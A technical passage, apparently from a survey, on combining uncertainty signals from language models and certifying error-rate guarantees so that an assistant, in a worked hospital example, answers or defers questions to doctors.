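$$\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_K s_K.$$

Fitting finds the constant $b$ and the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. On the hospital's record, with each signal coded 1 for a warning and 0 for a calm reading, a token warning multiplies the odds of error by 2.4 and an agreement warning by 13.8.

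Tree ensembles are more flexible. A decision tree sorts questions by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether agreement is below 0.7. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random part of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Trees can learn that a signal matters only in some circumstances. For instance, if answer length is among the inputs, they could learn the rule that Seifi and colleagues built by hand, which uses token entropy for short answers and P(True) for long ones.

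A weighted average of the scores is even easier to fit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) lets users tune the weights on answers they have graded, because the ranking of individual scores varied greatly between sets of questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes an older version that gives part of the weight to agreement between samples and the rest to the model's assessment of its own answer.

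All of these methods fit the weights together. When both signals warn, the hospital's actual error rate is 63%, and working out how much each warning changes the odds of error by itself and then multiplying overstates it. A token warning is 3.0 times as common among the hospital's wrong answers as among its right ones (69% against 22.75%), and an agreement warning is 5.2 times as common (79% against 15.25%). Before either signal is read, the odds of error are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying gives $0.25 \times 3.03 \times 5.18 = 3.93$, which is an 80% chance of error.

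| Signals | Actual error rate | Logistic regression | Signals treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calm | 5.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Only token probability warns | 10.0% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Only agreement warns | 40.0% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Both warn | 63.0% | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The shortcut counts the same evidence twice, because token probability and agreement both depend on the model's distribution over answers. When both signals point the same way, the estimate goes too far in that direction. A hospital with a threshold of 4% would wrongly let the assistant answer the 600 calm questions. The effect is worst when two signals are copies of each other. An agreement warning alone implies a 56% chance of error. If the designer adds a second signal that always warns at the same time and treats it as independent, the estimate rises to 87%, although the second signal adds no information.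 Sample agreement and semantic entropy are close to being copies when they use the same ten runs. Logistic regression would split the weight between the copies and leave the estimate at 56%.

### What recalibrating one signal leaves unchanged

Recalibrating badly calibrated token probabilities does not remove the need for a second signal. On the hospital's record, recalibration would put the chance of error at 43% with a token warning (138 wrong out of 320) and 9% without one (62 out of 680). Both estimates are accurate, but the 320 questions include 120 with an error rate of 10% and 200 with an error rate of 63%, and no rescaling of token probability can separate the two groups. At a threshold of 0.2, the assistant still defers all 320, and the total cost is still 1,260 with an error cost of 10.

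Rabanser and Papernot analyse the gap between a real system's accuracy at a given answer rate and the accuracy of a perfect ranking. They trace it to five sources: unavoidable noise in the labels, the limits of the model, ranking error, chance in a finite sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed conditions. Ranking error at an answer rate $c$ is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong questions:

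$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[1-\eta \mid \text{the safest share } c] - E[1-\eta \mid \text{the share } c \text{ the system answers}],$$

where $\eta$ is now the true chance of error on each question. A recalibration that never changes the order of two scores keeps the same questions at the top of the list. At every answer rate, the system therefore answers the same questions and makes the same errors.

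The hospital can calculate how much of this loss a second signal would remove. When the assistant uses token probability alone, it answers 680 questions and gets 9.1% of them wrong. If it ranked questions by the error rate for their pattern of warnings, it would answer the 600 questions with no warning and 80 of those with only a token warning. About 38 of those 680 answers, or 5.6%, would be wrong.

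Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It preserves the order of the answers to one question but can change how two questions rank by the probability of their top answers. Suppose one question has two answers, at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has one answer at 0.55 and 45 others at 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.99, so the second question overtakes the first. Rabanser and Papernot consider the effect real but small. On images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration and left the gap to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the images, reduced the gap the most.

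They also describe how to check whether a richer score would help. The designer trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them no better than the first model's own confidence does, little ranking error remains.

### Multiplying confidence and consistency

Some combinations use a fixed formula and need no graded answers. One is CoCoA, which multiplies two uncertainty scores. Hobelsberger and colleagues found it the most reliable overall of the four methods they tested. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, derive it from minimum Bayes risk, a method for choosing among a model's possible outputs. This method treats the right answer as if it were a random draw from the model's own distribution, and defines the risk of returning an answer as its average loss over such draws.

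If the loss is 1 whenever the drawn string differs at all from the returned one, the risk is 1 minus the sequence probability. If the loss is the difference in meaning, the risk is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples. Confidence and consistency are therefore the same kind of quantity under two different losses. CoCoA multiplies the difference in meaning by $u(y \mid x)$, the model's uncertainty about the exact string. With $M$ samples $y_i$ and a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, this gives

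$$U = u(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr).$$

The theory permits this product, but it also permits a sum. The factor $u$ is the same for every draw, so the designer could just as well define the loss as a sum and get $u$ plus the average dissimilarity. The reason to multiply is that it worked better than adding in Vashurin and colleagues' experiments. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B as prediction-rejection ratios, measured over the first half of the answers to be deferred. A ratio of 0 matches random deferral, and 1 matches a perfect ranking.

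| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Consistency | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Product of the two | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

The gain is large for translation and small for question answering. Some version of CoCoA was the best score for each of the three models and three tasks. Vashurin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict consistency from the model's internal states, so the system doesn't need repeated samples when in use. Training the network doesn't require correct answers, and using it lowered the ratio for question answering only from 0.451 to 0.449.

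The name CoCoA now covers two different rules. Vashurin and colleagues multiply uncertainties, so the result is low if either signal's uncertainty is low. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) uses the same name for multiplying confidences, which gives a high uncertainty if either confidence is low. For the anaemia question, multiplying uncertainties gives $0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.065$. Multiplying confidences gives $0.35 \times 0.90 = 0.315$, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.685. If the hospital treated these uncertainties as chances of error, the assistant would answer under the first rule and defer under the second.

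### How much fitted combinations gain

Chauhan and colleagues, who work or worked at CVS Health, compared fitted combinations of uncertainty scores with single scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which have all since been superseded. They used nine data sets. Two covered maths problems, two factual questions, one reading comprehension and two programming problems, and the other two consisted of paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. They split these paragraphs into single claims. They drew ten samples per question and computed up to 19 scores from token probabilities, agreement between samples and the model's assessment of its own answer.

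They then fitted four kinds of combination (logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a weighted average) on 70% of each data set and tested them on the rest, over 25 random splits. With the two programming sets pooled, there were 32 model-task pairs. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of them. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, a set of maths problems, where the best combination reached 0.85 and the best single score 0.86. The other was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where both reached 0.78.

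Chauhan and colleagues note that they picked the best single score using the test data, which inflates its result. They also picked the best of four combination methods after seeing the results. Luck has more effect when choosing among up to 19 scores than among four methods, so the comparison probably still favours the single scores. A designer who had chosen logistic regression beforehand, as they recommend, would have beaten the best single score in 25 settings, tied in five and lost in two, judging by AUROC to two decimal places. Combining still does better by this stricter count, though 30 out of 32 overstates what a designer can expect from any one method.

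The gains are moderate. The next table shows average AUROC, calculated from Chauhan and colleagues' figures, over the 20 combinations of model and short-answer data set.

| Scores available | Best single score | Best combination | Pairs where the combination won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |
| Only those that need no token probabilities | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| Only token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |

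When the system used all the scores, it ranked 18% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, down from 21%. The largest gain was on hard maths problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.898. Gains on programming problems and the mushroom paragraphs were only 0.01 to 0.02.

Combining several token-probability scores from one answer barely helps, probably because the scores are different summaries of the same few numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, the best single score had an AUROC of 0.542 and the best combination had 0.539, both close to guessing. For GPT-4o on the same questions, the figures were 0.842 and 0.852, so the model family matters more here than how the scores are combined.

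Chauhan and colleagues describe combinations without token probabilities as nearly as effective as full ones, which is generous. These combinations reliably beat the individual scores they use, but their average of 0.787 is no higher than that of the best single score from the full list. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash on the factual questions of HotpotQA, they did better than the full combination (0.857 against 0.822). This is weak evidence that extra signals do harm, because the best single score was also higher in the list without token probabilities (0.828) than in the full list (0.818), which can't happen if both lists cover the same answers.

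Other experiments also show that combining signals can help, but that adding more eventually stops helping. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) fitted logistic regression to four signals on maths problems and raised AUROC from 0.844 for one of them alone to 0.878 for all four. Phillips and colleagues improved on entropy by adding a trained probe of the model's internal states. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), the best detector used three of four internal signals, and adding the fourth didn't help. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) fits a logistic regression to several signals, compares it with each signal alone on held-out data, and keeps a single signal whenever that one is strictly better. This check is easy to add and protects against cases where fitting only adds noise.

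Better calibration may matter more for deferral than the gain in ranking, because Chow's rule requires a probability. The best combination had the lowest calibration error in 29 of Chauhan and colleagues' 32 settings, and its error never exceeded 0.06. Calibration depends heavily on how the signals are combined. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83, but their calibration errors were 0.42 and 0.08. Because its weights sum to 1, the weighted average can't shift or stretch the scale as logistic regression can. Even a small average calibration error doesn't guarantee a limit on a deployed system's mistakes, and establishing one takes a separate procedure.

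### Labels, drift and opacity

Fitting a combination requires graded past answers, and in medicine grading takes an expert's time. Chauhan and colleagues reply that a designer needs graded answers anyway to find the best single score, and can use the same ones to fit a combination. The any-warning rule also needs graded answers to set its thresholds.

In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, some gains appeared with only about 100 labels. The weighted average often stopped improving at 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression at 200 to 300, while tree ensembles needed 300 to 500. Chauhan and colleagues report that *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) also found that linear combinations beat the best single score with 100 labels.

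But the number of errors among the labels (or of right answers, if those are rarer) limits the fit. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 94% of the BigMath problems, so 100 labels would contain only about six errors for learning the weights of 19 scores. Gemini on BigMath was also one of the two settings where no combination beat the best single score. In the hospital's record, 100 questions would include about 12 with only a token warning, and one of those answers would be wrong. A hospital with a good model and few labels may do better with one signal and a threshold.

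Labels also help less on long answers. Using Llama 3 8B, Kang and colleagues compared two scores trained on labelled answers with several untrained ones. On trivia, the trained scores had AUROCs of 0.861 and 0.850, against 0.809 for the best untrained score. On biographies containing many separate claims, the trained scores had AUROCs of 0.677 and 0.651, below the 0.698 for the model's stated confidence.

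A second objection is that weights fitted to last year's questions may be wrong for this year's. Chauhan and colleagues tested this by fitting combinations on one data set and using them on another of the same kind, such as a second set of maths problems. The best transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a combination fitted on the second data set, and in 13 cases it was no lower. They did not test transfer between kinds of task, such as from maths to factual questions, or between models.

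AUROC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are still right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 7% of HotpotQA questions and 69% of SimpleQA questions, so its overall odds of error were about 30 times as high on SimpleQA. If right answers have the same distribution of scores in both sets, and so do wrong answers, a combination fitted on HotpotQA would rank SimpleQA answers just as well, but an answer it gave a 5% chance of error would really have a 61% chance. A few new labels would be enough to correct the constant $b$, and the weights could stay the same. A threshold on a single signal can also catch a different share of errors on new questions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* measures this by setting a threshold that catches a chosen share of errors on one set of questions, then recording how far the share it catches on another set is from that target.

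The any-warning rule has one advantage under drift. Suppose the model's stated confidence was high on every calibration question, so the regression learned to give it almost no weight. Then a garbled patient record makes stated confidence drop to 20% while the other signals show no warning. The any-warning rule defers, but the fitted combination doesn't, because it was never fitted to that pattern. The remedy is to defer whenever the readings fall outside the range of the calibration data, which keeps the any-warning rule for cases those data don't cover.

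The last objection is that a combined score is opaque. A doctor who receives a question marked "0.63" can't tell what went wrong. This objection applies more to an ensemble of several hundred trees than to logistic regression, where the doctor can see how much each reading added to the odds. But logistic regression doesn't always perform as well. On reading comprehension with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the random forest. Its weights are also hard to interpret when signals overlap, since weight can shift between two readings from the same ten runs from one fit to the next with almost no change in the predictions. The hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by sending the doctor the readings and the record behind the estimate: of 200 past questions on which both signals gave a warning, the assistant got 126 wrong.

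## The case for controlling the error rate of the whole policy

Both a single signal and a fitted formula can be wrong about new questions. On another view, the hospital can choose any rule for answering or deferring, test it on calibration data not used to choose it, and put an upper bound on the rule's error rate. It then doesn't need to know which signal to believe, or whether any of them is calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach, using uncertainty scores only to rank questions and basing its guarantee on the errors among accepted answers in held-out data. Bad signals reduce the number of questions the system can answer but don't weaken the guarantee.

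Tuning a threshold until past errors look acceptable does not guarantee that future errors will stay within a target. Phillips and colleagues tuned a threshold on biomedical questions, and it let through far more errors on new questions than its target allowed. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that informal rules for abstaining exceeded their error targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

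### Three meanings of a 5% error rate

A promise of "at most 5% errors" could refer to any of these rates:

- **Set coverage:** the prediction set misses the right answer on at most 5% of all questions, including those the system defers.
- **Wrong answers among all questions:** the system answers at most 5% of all questions wrongly. Deferred questions count in the total but never as errors.
- **Selective risk:** at most 5% of the answers the system gives are wrong.

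The last two are linked by the answer rate:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{share of all questions answered wrongly}}{\text{answer rate}}.$$

If a system answers half of its questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, 10% of its answers are wrong. A doctor who reads those answers needs to know the 10% figure, because the system gives the doctor no answers to the questions it defers.

A system can get a smaller share of all questions wrong just by answering fewer of them. Without deferral, the hospital's assistant is wrong on 20% of questions. If it deferred three-quarters of them at random, it would answer only 5% of all questions wrongly, but one answer in five would still be wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90%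 accuracy. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, a 160-fold difference, although their selective risks differ only tenfold, at 1% and 10%.

### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, can limit the share of all questions answered wrongly. It applies to errors that can only increase as a threshold is loosened. Wrong answers among all questions meet this condition, since answering more questions can't remove an error. With $n$ calibration questions and a limit of $\alpha$, the designer picks the loosest threshold for which

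$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the assistant answers the new question wrongly. With 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the hospital can loosen its threshold until the record contains 49 wrong answers. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the chance that the assistant answers it wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of calibration data.

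Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, because loosening the threshold can lower it by adding right answers or raise it by adding wrong ones. An earlier method, linear expectation constraints, was meant to get around this by picking the loosest threshold for which $(\text{wrong answers} + 1)/(\text{questions answered}) \le \alpha$. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this rule exceeds its target.

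The rule can fail when the uncertainty score is useless. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions, its score is random, and the limit is 10%. Every threshold then has a true error rate of 20%, so none is safe. But about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), the model gets all ten of the lowest-scoring calibration questions right, and the rule accepts a threshold because $(0+1)/10 = 0.10$. The rule has picked a threshold that did well on the calibration data by luck, and the model will still be wrong on about 20% of the new questions it answers.

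### An exact bound for one rule

Suppose the hospital fixes its rule before looking at the calibration data, and the rule gives $k$ wrong answers out of $n$. The exact upper bound $b$ on its selective risk solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

If the true selective risk were equal to the upper bound $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors would be only $\delta$. The bound is therefore below the true risk for at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible calibration samples. When the assistant deferred on agreement warnings, 42 of its 720 answers were wrong, or 5.8%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound is 7.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives 10.4% for the same data.

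But the hospital can't claim this 7.5%, because it set the agreement threshold on these same 1,000 questions and then picked the agreement rule after comparing it with others. Some rules look better than they are by luck, and those rules are more likely to be picked. Suppose 20 rules all have a selective risk just above the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Nearby thresholds accept mostly the same questions, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

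The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of rules tested. The table shows how this changes the bound for 42 errors in 720 answers, assuming the hospital listed the rules in advance.

| Rules tested | Confidence required for each | Upper bound on selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 9.3% |

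The hospital could also split the record, choosing a rule on 500 questions and testing it on the other 500. If the test half had the same error rate, with 21 wrong answers out of 360, the bound would be 8.3% however many rules the hospital had tried on the first half.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the exact bound to search for a threshold. Its algorithm sorts the calibration questions by confidence and tests the middle question's confidence as the threshold. If the bound is below the limit, the algorithm tries a looser threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the range, so 1,000 questions take ten steps, and each step uses a tenth of $\delta$.

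They tested the algorithm on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, a limit of 1% gave an error rate of 0.92% on new images, and the classifier answered 78.6% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a limit of 2% gave an error rate of 1.87%, but the classifier answered only 21.3% of the time. The error rate on new images was below the limit in all 38 experiments.

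The published bounds are too tight for their stated confidence of 99.9%. In the CIFAR-10 case, the calibration half contained about 31 errors in 3,911 answers. The exact 99.9% bound for those counts is about 1.3%, even without a correction for the search, while the table gives 0.99%. The tests suggest that the thresholds worked well, but they don't support that level of confidence.

### Learn then Test

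A rule that uses two signals has two thresholds, so there is no single scale to search. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate rules before looking at the calibration data. Ten thresholds for token probability and ten for agreement make 100 pairs.
2. For each pair, start from the assumption that its selective risk is above the limit. Compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the limit.
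3. Use a correction for multiple tests to decide which pairs pass, so that the chance of passing even one unsafe pair is at most $\delta$.
4. Pick any pair that passed, such as the one that answers the most questions.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair that passed is safe, so the designer can use the same data to choose among them without further correction.

The correction for testing several rules can determine which rule the hospital may use. Suppose the hospital had fixed its signal thresholds on older data, and the error limit is 8%. Deferring on any warning gives 30 errors in 600 answers, which has a p-value of 0.003. Deferring on agreement warnings has a p-value of 0.016. With a Bonferroni correction over the four simple rules, a rule needs a p-value of 0.0125 or less, so only the any-warning rule passes and the assistant answers 600 questions.

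Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss if the designer can guess in advance which rules are safest. The hospital tests the rules in a fixed order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. If it tests the any-warning rule first, then the agreement rule, then the all-warnings rule, the first two pass. The assistant can then use the agreement rule and answer 720 questions. No correction is necessary because an unsafe rule can pass only if the first unsafe rule in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

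With two or more thresholds, the best order for testing their combinations is rarely obvious. *Learn then Test* suggests learning it from a separate part of the data. The method can also limit several error rates at once. One experiment on CIFAR-10 used one threshold to reject unfamiliar images and another to set the size of the prediction set. It limited false rejections to 5% and missed labels among the accepted images to 1%, with 90% confidence that both limits held. The system still rejected over 99% of images from a different collection.

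Kotte proves that the guarantee also holds for a fitted combination of signals if the designer fits it on data separate from the calibration set. The hospital could therefore fit a logistic regression on one part of its record and certify a threshold for it on another. The guarantee would hold even if the regression's probabilities were all wrong.

### Extending a threshold already known to be safe

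Wang, Ye and colleagues propose a method for searching for a threshold without testing each one separately. The designer first uses separate data to certify a strict threshold, called the anchor, whose error rate is below the limit by some margin. The search may then loosen the threshold only far enough to include a fixed number of additional calibration questions. The margin would cover the errors even if the AI answered every question in that extra range wrongly.

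Let $p_0$ be the anchor's answer rate and $r_0$ its selective risk. The margin is $\eta = p_0(\alpha - r_0)$. With $n$ calibration questions, the search can extend by about $(n+1)\eta/(1-\alpha)$ questions. Suppose the hospital knows that the any-warning rule answers 60% of questions with a selective risk of 5%, and the limit $\alpha$ is 10%. The margin is then $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, so with 1,000 calibration questions the search can extend by about 33.

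The method adds little when the system already defers most questions, because an anchor that answers few questions has a small margin however accurate it is. Its guarantee is also weaker than the exact bound's, because it holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that the method usefully increased the answer rate on three sets of questions, though it was conservative when the margin was small.

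### Set coverage among the accepted questions

A hospital that uses conformal sets may want them to contain the right answer 95% of the time on the questions the assistant accepts, not just on average over all questions. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, call this selection-conditional coverage. They cite a drug-discovery data set in which more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong, although the nominal miss rate was 1%. Those sets attract attention because they look promising, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a group picked that way.

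Their method computes the conformal threshold from a reference set of the calibration questions that would also have been selected in the new question's place. These remain exchangeable with the new question after selection. If the hospital accepts every question without an agreement warning, the reference set is the 720 calibration questions without one. For 95% sets, the threshold is the 685th lowest of their scores. When selection depends on the whole batch of questions, such as the ten most confident of the day, the method must repeat the selection with each calibration question swapped in for the new one.

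This still controls set coverage, not selective risk. The assistant's answer was right on 678 of the 720 accepted questions, but the 95% sets must cover 685, so some sets need a second answer. If the assistant then defers those questions, it makes a further selection, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the one-answer sets that remain. A designer who wants the assistant to answer only when the set contains one answer should bound the selective risk directly.

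Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, consider a system that takes a batch of questions and reports only the prediction sets that are small enough to be useful. They enlarge the sets slightly to limit the expected share of reported sets that miss the right answer. For large batches, this is close to limiting the error rate among the accepted questions. But Jin and Ren point out that for a single question it limits only the chance that the system reports a set and the set is wrong, since reporting nothing counts as zero errors. Any ordinary conformal set already satisfies that limit. An assistant that handles one patient at a time therefore gets a guarantee that averages over all questions, including those it doesn't answer, and the error rate among the answers it gives can exceed the limit.

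### Merging conflicting conformal sets

A designer can build a separate conformal set from each signal, and the sets may conflict. Suppose three 95% sets for a patient are {B12}, {B12, folate} and {folate, B6}. In *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) compare ways to combine such sets when nobody knows how their errors depend on one another. The union keeps answers found in any set, the intersection keeps those found in all of them, and a majority vote keeps those found in more than half.

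| Method | Merged set | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Union | B12, folate, B6 | 5% |
| Majority vote | B12, folate | 7.5% |
| Intersection | empty | 15% |

The union of the sets keeps the original guarantee but is usually too large, so a rule that answers only when the set contains a single answer would defer more often. The intersection is smaller, but it excludes the right answer whenever any of the sets does. With $K$ sets at error level $\alpha$, its miss rate can reach $K\alpha$.

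The majority vote misses the right answer only if at least half the sets miss it. Since the sets miss it at an average rate of $\alpha$, the vote can miss it on at most $2\alpha$ of questions. For an odd number $K$ of sets, the limit falls to $2\alpha K/(K+1)$, which is 7.5% for three sets at $\alpha = 5\%$. The vote reaches this limit if exactly two of the three sets are wrong on 7.5% of questions, with each pair equally common, and no set is wrong on any other question. Each set is then wrong on 5% of questions, but the vote is wrong on 7.5%. To guarantee 5% after voting, the hospital would have to build each set at an error level of 3.3%.

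The actual miss rate depends on how the errors overlap. If the three sets missed independently, the majority vote would miss on only 0.7% of questions. If they were identical, it would miss on 5%. Signals from one model are likely to be closer to the second case. The set the vote produces is at most twice the average size of the sets that go into it. With two sets, "more than half" means both, so the vote is the same as the intersection.

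Conflict between conformal sets can be a reason to defer. The sets {B12} and {folate, B6} have no answer in common, so at least one must be wrong. Two 95% sets can be disjoint on at most 10% of questions, because each is wrong on at most 5%. If they are disjoint for more than 10% of new patients, by more than chance would explain, the hospital can tell before it learns any right answers that at least one guarantee no longer holds.

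The designer can also divide the error level unequally. A good signal might get 4% and a weak one 1%, for a total of 5%. In *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) choose the division that makes the merged set smallest on average, and use separate data to preserve the guarantee.

### Choosing the smallest set

An assistant with several valid sets might report the smallest one, since a one-answer set avoids a deferral. This breaks the guarantee, because a set may be small because it has left out the right answer. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* with sets built by flipping a biased coin. Each set contains every possible answer with probability 0.95 and is empty otherwise, so it is a valid 95% set. The smallest of four independent sets is empty whenever any of them is, which happens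 on $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%, of questions.

Dependence between the sets can make the result much worse. Suppose that on every question, one of 20 sets, chosen uniformly at random, is empty and the other 19 contain every possible answer. Each set has 95% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so it never contains the right answer.

The Bonferroni correction works here too. With four sets to choose from, the designer builds each at an error level of 1.25% and can then pick any of them. Hegazy and colleagues offer a milder correction that makes the choice partly random, so that it depends less on the sizes of the sets. In one version, the designer only halves the error level of each set, and the method never picks from the largest half of the sets. A designer who chooses a signal in advance, or by its average set size on separate data, needs no correction.

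### How much a strict limit leaves to answer

A system that defers every question never breaks a limit on selective risk, so a guarantee means little without the answer rate. If a model's error rate $\mu$ on all questions is above the limit $\alpha$, even a perfect ranking of its answers requires the system to defer at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the questions. The hospital's assistant is wrong on 20% of questions, so a limit of 5% means deferring at least 15.8%. Kotte calculated this minimum for a 10% limit, using the average error rates of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

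| Questions | Error rate without deferral | Minimum share deferred |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| NQ Open (questions from web searches) | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| MMLU, science and maths | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| MMLU, humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% |

Real signals rank answers imperfectly, so systems have to defer more than this. Kotte tried to certify thresholds in 716 combinations of model, data set, uncertainty score and limit. At strict limits, Kotte certified 51 with a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with one that also uses the variance of the errors, and 80 (about 11%) with one based on a betting argument. Combining the scores improved the ranking slightly but didn't increase the number certified.

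A shortage of calibration data has a similar effect. Certifying a selective risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 answered questions even if every answer is correct, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 10%, the requirement is 29 questions. A single error among the most confident answers raises both numbers.

Improving a model's answers lowers the minimum error rate it can reach at a given answer rate, whereas improving its uncertainty signals can only bring it closer to that minimum. Zhang and colleagues trained three language models for accuracy alone, then used an uncertainty threshold to decide which answers to withhold. In 81 of 90 comparisons at the same answer rate, this gave a lower selective risk (the error rate among answers given) than the same threshold method on models without this training. It also did better on average than three methods that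 train a model to abstain, by 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points. A hospital that can't meet its error limit at a useful answer rate may gain more from a better model than from another uncertainty signal.

### Guarantees by group

A limit on the whole policy's error rate allows high error rates on some questions if the rates on others are low enough. With a 12% limit, the hospital could certify the rule that defers only on low token probability, provided it had fixed the rule in advance. The rule's selective risk is 9.1%, with an upper bound of 11.1%. But the rule still answers the 80 questions that only the agreement signal flags, and it gets 40% of them wrong, so the guarantee doesn't show that the assistant defers the right questions.

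Defenders of this approach reply that a designer can set a limit for each group that matters. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject at the bottom. They use the exact binomial bound to set a threshold for each group. A new question goes first to its most specific group and moves up the tree if that group has no certified threshold or its threshold rejects the question.

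They set a limit of 10% and tested the system on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within the limit in every group in all 500 trials, but their answer rates were 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Qwen3-4B deferred every question, and Llama still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points in its worst group.

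The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The method divides $\delta$ among the groups but not among the 100 thresholds it tries in each, so the stated confidence doesn't account for the search. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure would fix this. Salem and colleagues also reuse the same data at several levels of the tree, which keeps the answer rate higher but allows the error rate to exceed the limit. They estimate this excess at under 1% on average, but it could reach 34 percentage points on the small ARC set. Their version with separate data for each level avoids the excess but has less data for each threshold.

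Group guarantees also cover only groups the designer has thought of and the AI can identify before it answers. The patients with identical blood results, 40% of whom lack folate, would need their own group, with enough past cases to certify a threshold for it.

All these bounds assume that new questions resemble the calibration data. In Kotte's tests, a threshold calibrated on one data set exceeded its error limit on another in 14 of 16 cases, all of them cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit. A certificate must therefore describe the questions it covers, and the hospital has to keep checking a sample of answers to see whether the certificate still applies.

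## Whether the signals carry different information

Advocates of a single signal and advocates of combining several disagree first about how much the signals overlap. If sample agreement mostly repeats the information in token probability, the hospital can drop sample agreement and ignore most conflicts between the two. If sample agreement contains evidence that token probability lacks, a conflict changes the chance of error. Many studies measure the correlation between two signals, which answers only part of the question.

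### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation measures how closely two signals rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, while Spearman's compares only the order in which the signals rank the questions. Neither calculation includes whether the answers were right.

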